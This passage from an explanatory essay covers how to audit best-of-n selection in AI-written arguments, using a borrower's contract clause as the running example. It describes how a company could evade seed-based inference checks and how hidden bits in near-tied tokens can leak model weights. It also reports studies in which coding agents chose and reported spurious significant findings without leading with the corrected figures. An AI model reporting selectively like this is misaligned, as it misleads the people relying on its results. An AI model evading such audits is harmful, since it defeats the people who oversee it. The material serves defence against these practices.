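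The number of audits needed depends on how likely a check is to catch a bad answer. If one answer in ten is bad and a check catches 1% of bad answers, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching at least one. Logging reduces the system's capacity by 1% or less. To produce each proof, the prototype reruns the model inside an enclave on an ordinary processor, which takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer. The design also allows purely mathematical proofs, which don't require trusting the enclave's manufacturer but take much more computation.

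Guo and colleagues are trying to catch companies that save computing power or bill for tokens they never generated, whereas a company that writes nineteen extra drafts uses more computing power. In their design, the company also draws its own random number for each answer, so it could discard nineteen answers and still prove that the twentieth was genuine. Supplying R from outside the company would prevent this here too.

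| | Token-DiFR | EigenAI | IMMACULATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a check establishes | The draft fits the seed, within a tolerance | The seed produces exactly this draft | The draft follows from logged scores close to the claimed model's |
| Whom to trust | An auditor with the weights | Most of the verifiers, and the enclaves | The auditor, and the enclave in the prototype |
| Cost to normal service | None | About 1.8% slower | Up to 1% less capacity |
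| Cost of one check | One pass over the draft | A full rerun by each verifier | 400–900 times the original answer's running time |
| Who needs the weights | The auditor | The verifiers' enclaves | Only the company |

Mathematical proofs are improving but remain slow for large models. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) reports a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model that took 450 seconds on a GPU. Lim and Yong produced one for a 70-billion-parameter model in 21 minutes, excluding the much longer time needed to run the model in a form the proof could handle. Their proof covered only a small random sample of the computation, and a single faulty part had a 1.9% chance of being in it. Song notes that *FlashProve-Next* doesn't prevent the company from retrying with its own random number.

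### Searches that the seeds don't cover

A company could search for a persuasive argument before the session begins and put it in the prompt. Every permitted seed would then produce some version of that argument. The company could truthfully report a count of one on the label, and rerunning the seed would reproduce the draft, even if it had already made thousands of attempts.

The safeguard is to fix the prompt before the company has seen the contract. The company would commit to one template for all its customers, and the auditor would check that the company added only the contract and the borrower's question. The company might still have found the template through a long search on other contracts. As with selection through training, the remedy is to measure how often arguments written with that template convince people of wrong readings.

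The company could also search by repeating the whole procedure five times, with twenty drafts each time, and showing the borrower the best result. If she discounted for only twenty drafts, she would accept 23% of wrong readings instead of 5%. The company could also keep the session in which the spot checks happened to miss its false entries. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, an auditor samples 100 of 1,000 items, ten of which are bad. The company escapes detection 35% of the time with one attempt and 88% with five hidden attempts.

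Their solution is to give each audit a name in advance and have the servers accept only one commitment under that name. For the borrower, the name could combine her identity, the contract and the question about clause 12. The name should not include the answer, because otherwise the company could open a separate session for each possible reading. Afterward, her software would query the servers for the commitment they hold.

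The company also sees R before she sees any result, so it could abandon a disappointing session and blame a fault. Under NoCherry's rule, a registered session that the company doesn't complete counts as a failed audit. This is harsh on companies with real technical faults. A milder rule would let the company try again but add the abandoned drafts to the count, so a second session of twenty would make the label "best of 40".

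Fake customers wouldn't help the company much, as long as each borrower gets her own R. A fake customer's drafts come from different seeds, so the company couldn't reuse them for a real borrower. It could use what it learned from them only by changing her prompt, which the fixed template is meant to prevent.

### Tolerance as extra selection

The auditor's tolerance for rounding errors also gives the company some choice. When two tokens are nearly tied, the auditor has to accept either, so the company can try both and keep the better draft. One such choice doubles the number of drafts available from a seed, and b independent choices of this kind multiply it by 2^b. With n seeds, the effective count can therefore reach

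n × 2^b,

where b is the number of bits of choice that the tolerance leaves in each draft. The table assumes that the borrower discounts for twenty drafts and would accept 5% of wrong readings if that were the true count.

| Bits of choice per draft (b) | Largest effective count | Wrong readings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5% |
| 1 | 40 | 10% |
| 2 | 80 | 19% |
| 4 | 320 | 56% |
| 8 | 5,120 | almost 100% |

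Eight bits is a plausible figure for an argument of 400 tokens. If 2% of the tokens are near-ties between two acceptable options, the company gets eight yes-or-no choices. Research on stolen model weights is relevant because a thief can hide data in the same choices, and it suggests a similar number. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) found that checking against seeds could slow such a leak more than 200-fold. But in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), some attacks that used only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.02 bits per token, a 400-token argument has room for eight bits.

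The true effective count would usually be well below n × 2^b. Two drafts that split at token 350 are near-duplicates because they share most of their argument. Trying all 5,120 would also cost more than $100 at the earlier price per draft. But a company could raise false acceptances from 5% to 56% with only sixteen versions per seed, or four bits, if the versions were different enough.

Discounting for the largest possible count would again penalize honest companies too heavily. In the bell-curve example, allowing for 5,120 drafts instead of twenty would cut the borrower's acceptance of right readings from 52% to about 1%. Exact reruns are a better safeguard because they reduce b to zero. If the company can't use the required hardware, the auditor could regenerate the winning draft in full and send the borrower that version instead, so the company would gain nothing from any choices it had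 made between near-tied tokens.

Some proof systems allow far more choice of tokens than rounding requires. At its default settings, *FlashProve-Next* can accept a response in which almost half of the tokens break the sampling rule. That would leave nearly 200 tokens of the borrower's argument open to manipulation, so the seeds would hardly limit the count. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the tokens makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work and still leaves up to 40 tokens open. Song chose the defaults to catch companies that swap in a cheaper model, and checking only for large deviations makes sense for that purpose.

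### Who could run the checks

Token-DiFR is easiest to use with open models, whose weights anybody can download. A consumer group could rent GPUs, check a random selection of contracts and publish the results. The company would have to use standard sampling software and let the auditor see its prompts, but it wouldn't need to change the model.

The developers of the leading commercial models keep their weights secret and won't give them to every auditor. A developer could let an accounting firm or a regulator run the checks on its own premises, or run them itself. Song objects that a signed statement from the company under suspicion proves little. That objection is weaker if the company selling contract advice buys its model from a separate developer. The developer doesn't profit directly when the borrower accepts a wrong reading, and it can confirm that a draft came from a given seed without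 revealing its weights. It does earn more when its customers generate more drafts, so it isn't completely neutral.

This works only if the developer lets customers set the seed and keeps old model versions available for as long as a dispute might last. The auditor also needs either the borrower's permission to read her contract or an enclave that keeps the contract private.

*IMMACULATE* spreads its checks over a service that answers billions of requests a day, so they add little to the workload. A contract assistant with a thousand customers a day couldn't do that, because 3,000 audits would be three times its normal traffic. A developer, a regulator or a trade association could audit many small companies together, but each company would still need enough checks of its own to reveal whether it was cheating.

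The borrower's part could take very little computation, because it doesn't require running the model. Her phone could supply R, check the auditor's signature and query the servers to find out whether the company had opened any other sessions for her question.

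## Can rerunning the AI replace the disclosed count?

Rerunning the AI can partly replace the disclosed count. The borrower needs the count only to judge how easily the company could have produced such a convincing argument if the AI's reading of clause 12 were wrong. Anyone who can rerun the whole system can measure that directly, and the measurement includes the effects of training, hidden reasoning and near-duplicate drafts. But the reruns must search as extensively as the original run, and for prose they also require a supply of questions with known answers. The most developed methods come from data analysis, where AI agents now choose which result to report.

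### Measuring an AI analyst's selection

A coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs, can try dozens of analyses of a dataset within minutes and report one. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data on a job-support program that had no effect on any outcome, and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single test chosen in advance would have given a false positive 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a false positive 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

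Suppose the agent reports an analysis with a p-value of u. If there is no real effect and nobody selected the analysis, the chance of a p-value that low is u. The reader instead needs the chance of such a p-value among the occasions when the agent reports this analysis. By Bayes' rule,

corrected p-value = u × λ,

where

λ = P(agent reports the analysis, given a p-value of u or lower) / P(agent reports the analysis).

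An agent that would report the same analysis whatever the result has a λ of 1 and needs no correction. For an agent that always reports the smallest of n independent p-values, λ is (1 − (1 − u)^n) / u, which is equivalent to the Šidák correction. With n = 20 and a p-value of 5%, λ is 12.8 and the corrected p-value is the borrower's 64%. Milder selection also raises the false positive rate. If there is no effect and an agent reports an analysis with probability 1 − p, where p is the analysis's p-value, then λ is 2 − u and a 5% test gives a false positive 9.75% of the time.

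Estimating λ does not require knowing n. Gunsilius and colleagues draw many random subsamples of the original data and run the agent's finished program on each one, which takes almost no compute. They separate the favorable subsamples, where the p-value is u or lower, from the rest. Then they give fresh copies of the agent the original prompt with one subsample each and measure the share of copies that choose the same analysis again. If a1 is that share among the favorable subsamples and a0 is the share among the rest, the overall rate is u·a1 + (1 − u)·a0, because favorable datasets would occur with probability u if there were no effect.

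In one of their examples, GPT-6-Luna had survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries. The prompt came from an imaginary researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, who wanted the most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. The agent ran the same regression on six questions about welfare and chose the one about helping the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate". More immigration went with less support, with a p-value of 0.0123. In the reruns, each on 16 of the 46 countries, the agent chose this analysis again in 79 of 500 favorable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. So

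overall rate = 0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064 ≈ 0.0652

λ = 0.158 / 0.0652 ≈ 2.42

corrected p-value = 0.0123 × 2.42 ≈ 0.030.

The agent had selected its result, but the result was still significant after the correction.

On the simulated data with no effects, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, using 640 reruns per finding. On data from three published studies with a fake treatment, it cut the rate from 97% to 5.9%. The correction also makes real effects easier to miss. When the job program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected an effect 79% of the time and the corrected test 49.5%. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. The method gives no estimate when no rerun chooses the original analysis. This happened in 19 of 99 datasets with no effect, and Gunsilius and colleagues treated those results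 as not significant.

The mathematics requires the agent to select about as strongly on a small subsample as on the full data. If it doesn't, more reruns can't fix the difference.

### Why an agent's own count falls short

Agents often report how many tests they ran and correct for them. In another example, GPT-6.1-Sol analyzed data that the economists Card and Krueger collected from fast-food restaurants before and after a minimum wage increase. It found a p-value of 0.027. It then counted 26 analyses and applied a Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni, which raised the p-value to 0.70. The correction based on reruns raised the original p-value only to 0.053.

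The count of 26 was too small because it left out analyses the agent would have tried with slightly different data, and a valid list must include everything it might have reported. On subsamples of the restaurants, the agent's own count ranged from 6 to 194, and at least a quarter of the reruns reported an analysis outside the original 26. The reruns produced 129 distinct analyses. Yet correcting for even 26 was far too harsh, because that correction allows for an agent that reports whichever result looks best. GPT-6.1-Sol tended toward certain analyses for reasons other than their results, and it was only about twice as likely to report this one when the data favored it.

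The disclosed count and λ differed widely for Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the same restaurant data, the model looked at about 30 results but did not lead with the smallest p-value. It chose the same analysis in about 90% of reruns, whether or not the data were favorable, so its λ was 1.00. Correcting for 30 tests would have made its result non-significant, even though no correction was needed. Sonnet sometimes recognized the famous study, but hiding the data's origin hardly changed λ. The same model selected heavily when analyzing the simulated job program, so a λ measured on one task can't be applied to another.

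The agents also never returned the corrected p-value as their main result, and only 7–25% of the reports with a significant finding gave the corrected figure in the opening.

The disclosed count is a better guide for best-of-n software, because the software always picks the top-scoring draft. It is less useful when an AI agent runs its own search and decides when a draft is good enough.

### Where a result falls among the alternatives

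Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, keep the data fixed and vary the analysis. They gave AI agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, such as whether immigration weakens support for welfare or whether coffee is healthy. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions. Of 160 reports, 137 (86%) passed an AI review for major errors. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics read 40 reports, and a majority of them passed 78%. A careful reader of one report therefore usually can't tell that somebody with the opposite belief would have received an equally respectable one.

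Their remedy, Agentic Bootstrap, has four steps. First, a model writes several personas, here one for immigration, one against and one neutral. Next, twenty agents per persona each try about 100 analyses, and the system logs all of them. AI reviewers then discard the flawed analyses, which left 4,392 of about 6,000 for the immigration question. The last step is to calculate the m-value, which is twice the share of surviving analyses whose results are on the same side as the reported result and at least as extreme. A low m-value means that few other defensible analyses would have matched the result. The whole exercise cost about $100. One human team's strongly negative finding had an m-value of 0.03, and 13.5% of the human teams' results had m-values below 0.05, nearly three times the share expected if the teams had picked at random from the agents' analyses.

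An m-value depends on which analyses the collection contains. Gunsilius and colleagues note that adding a strongly anti-immigration persona could make an extreme negative result look ordinary, even though the data and the result were unchanged. They also repeated the persona experiment with newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Miao and colleagues had used, 22 of 37 agents found a significant effect in the direction of their assigned belief. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none did. Personas may therefore no longer reveal the full range of possible analyses. GPT-6-Luna's finding about the unemployed had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, even though reruns on subsamples showed clear selection.

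For arguments, a similar comparison could recover the count itself, though nobody seems to have tried it. An auditor would use the company's model and prompt to generate a few hundred single drafts for the borrower's reading, then score them with the company's selector. If the draft originally shown was the best of n, the share of single drafts that beat it would average 1/(n + 1), which is 50% for one draft and 4.8% for the best of twenty. One contract gives a very rough estimate, but fifty contracts from a service that always wrote twenty independent drafts would usually put n between about 16 and 28. That is precise enough to show that a "best of 2" label is false, and at 200 drafts per contract it would cost roughly $220. The auditor needs the company's own selector because a different scoring model would make n look smaller than it was.

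If the chosen justification beats 95% of the drafts from the same system, that is evidence that it was selected, but not that its reading is wrong. To test whether the reading is wrong, the auditor has to compare arguments for right conclusions with arguments for wrong ones.

### Searching equally hard for the opposite conclusion

The auditor can rerun the system that produced the borrower's argument, keeping the same model, prompt, selector and number of drafts, but instruct it to argue that clause 12 caps only what she owes for late accounts. The auditor also needs winning arguments for right and wrong readings of settled clauses, rated by people like the borrower who don't know which readings are right, as in the direct measurement of the best of n described earlier.

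The share of winners for wrong readings that are at least as convincing as her argument works like a p-value. If 30 of 200 are, the system can match her argument for about 15% of wrong readings. To accept only 5% of wrong readings, she would accept only arguments that beat 95% of those winners. A few hundred winners are enough to estimate that threshold roughly, whereas estimating the Šidák threshold would take thousands of rated single drafts. Generating twenty drafts for each of 200 wrong readings would cost about $88.

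The opposing argument about her own clause lets her compare the two winning drafts and choose the reading with the better one, which the settled clauses can't do. She doesn't need to know n, as long as both sides had the same number of drafts. The table uses the bell-curve example, in which drafts for right readings score one point higher on average.

| Drafts for the wrong reading | Drafts for the right reading | Chance that the wrong reading has the better winner |
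|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24% |
| 20 | 20 | 9% |
| 100 | 20 | 29% |
| 20 | 1 | 78% |

With twenty drafts for each side, the judge picks the right reading 91% of the time. When she sees only the best of twenty drafts for one reading, she is right 84% of the time, and that requires her to know the count and set her acceptance threshold perfectly.

The last row shows why it matters who performs the rerun. If a company writes twenty drafts for its own reading and one token draft for the other, the comparison can be worse than having none. Regenerating the drafts from seeds fixed in advance would show that the two searches were equal. Alternatively, the auditor could submit settled clauses as an ordinary customer and collect the arguments the company returns. These would reflect everything the company does, including drafts it never disclosed, so the auditor wouldn't need a count. They would also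 include mistakes the service makes in practice, which an auditor might not think to invent. As with bait contracts, this works only while the company can't recognize the tests.

### What prose lacks

Gunsilius and colleagues can make their correction without any examples of false findings because a p-value has a known distribution when there is no effect. The auditor needs the settled clauses because a persuasiveness score has no such distribution.

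The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of personas does for the m-value. Suppose an auditor's wrong readings are mostly absurd, and the winning argument for one of them is as good as the borrower's only 5% of the time. If the wrong readings the service argues for are subtler, the true figure might be 20%. The borrower would then think her argument is much stronger evidence than it is. Adding more absurd cases would make the 5% estimate more precise without correcting it.

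Prose also can't be executed, so an argument that quotes clause 12 of one contract can't be run on another to see whether it still works. Gunsilius and colleagues, by contrast, had programs to run. In some of the experiments, an agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose its analysis as the finished program took to run, so they could sort subsamples quickly before rerunning the agent.

An auditor also can't draw a random subsample of a contract, as they could with a survey, because removing part of a loan agreement makes it a different agreement. The nearest substitute is to edit the contract so that the answer changes. Without the words "under this clause", clause 12 would probably cap the borrower's whole liability, and the AI's reading would be right. The auditor could run the system on both versions and have separate groups of people rate the winning arguments. If the arguments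 are equally convincing with and without those words, they are no evidence of whether clause 12 caps the whole liability. A lawyer would have to check each edit, because another clause may rely on the deleted words.

The rerun also needs to use the same model version, because the vanishing persona effect suggests that measurements from one version may not apply to the next.

### Letting two sides compete

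A debate shows the borrower each side's winning argument and leaves her to compare them. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy rose when each side showed its best of 16 arguments. But the borrower still has to choose between the two arguments on merit, and they may differ in other ways that affect her choice.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people, who each read one AI debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgment, by repeating an early framing, using faulty logic, adding professional jargon or making the arguments longer. These changes moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14 points.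 The study was too small to show which of the four techniques worked.

Only one side received this treatment, so the result describes a debate in which one debater uses tricks and the other doesn't. That is closer to the lower rows of the table than to an equal search. If both sides selected for persuasiveness, the tricks might cancel or they might drown out the evidence, and the study doesn't show which.

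Speaking order seemed to matter more than any trick. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in each, so part of the 22-point gap could come from two stories being easier than the others. Still, a company that shows the borrower two arguments should randomize their order, which is easy to do.

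Readers who correctly identified the rewritten side were less likely to choose it (48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else), but only 30% identified it. Among the people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the others 46%. Liu and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that directing people to the evidence would help. For the borrower, the equivalent would be to start by comparing how each side deals with the words of clause 12.

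### A judge who took no part in the selection

Selection inflates an argument's score most for the judge whose reactions guided it. A fresh judge, who had no role in choosing the draft, sees less inflation. Suppose the selector's scores and the fresh judge's scores for drafts of the same reading both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ. A draft that is one standard deviation above average for the selector is then, on average, ρ standard deviations above average for the fresh judge. The best of twenty drafts averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on the selector's scale, so its expected inflation for the fresh judge is

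1.87 × ρ.

The last column of the table gives the share of wrong readings that the fresh judge would accept with a bar set for a single draft. Without selection, that bar would let through 5% of wrong readings.

| Correlation with the selector (ρ) | Average inflation, best of 20 | Wrong readings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 10% |
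| 0 | 0 | 5% |

Even at a correlation of 0.5, the fresh judge accepts more than four times as many wrong readings as the bar was meant to allow. Using a fresh judge therefore reduces the discount, but some discount is usually still needed. To estimate the correlation, ρ, an auditor could have the selector and the fresh judge score the same few hundred randomly chosen drafts.

That estimate could be too reassuring. If one draft in a hundred contains an invented precedent that fools both of them, the average correlation hardly changes, but a long search tends to find that kind of draft. Using an AI model from another developer doesn't solve this, since many wrong answers fool most AI judges. A lawyer would be a better choice than a second model, because legal training changes which arguments persuade someone.

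The debate study offers a hint that arguments selected for swaying AI judges also sway people. Before showing people the rewritten debates, Liu and colleagues tested them on six AI models. They kept a debate only if it moved at least one model toward the rewritten side and none away from it, and they wrote a new version of any debate that failed. The debates they kept moved people in the same direction. But the researchers didn't show people the rejected versions, so we can't tell how much of the 8.6 points came from the tricks and how much from the screening.

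A judge also counts as fresh for only one use. If the company shows a wrong reading to five independent fresh judges, each with a 5% chance of accepting it, and reports only a judge who accepts, the chance of a false acceptance is about 23%. The company could also use a fresh judge's verdict to choose the next draft, which would make that judge a selector.

When a language model labels the data for a study, the researcher can try prompts until one produces the desired result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that the researcher publish the prompt, the settings and the rules for which models qualify, then run the study on the first qualifying model released afterward. The researcher can't have used that model in any earlier selection, because it didn't exist yet.

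Thomas and colleagues tested 11 setups on 20 models with two tasks in which any effect was false. One task asked whether peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, were written by AI. The other asked which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. When a setup produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In a test they had preregistered, six of seven false effects disappeared with the next model. This protection stayed at 60% or more when a hypothetical cheat picked the most promising setup. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

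The cheat kept more of the advantage on the reviews than on the diaries. For the diaries, 27% of the false effects carried over to the successor model, hardly more than the 24% of all combinations of model and setup that produced a false effect. For the reviews, 26% carried over, compared with 12% of all combinations, so some setups that produced a false effect with one model tended to produce one with its successor too.

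The borrower's company could publish a commitment to its argument and let the next qualifying model judge it. A ten-day wait may be acceptable before signing a loan, but not for most questions people ask an AI. The company could instead commit to its prompt and have the new model write the argument, which would stop it from tuning the prompt to a model it already had. It would also have to commit to the number of drafts. Otherwise, it could start a new search on the day the model came out.
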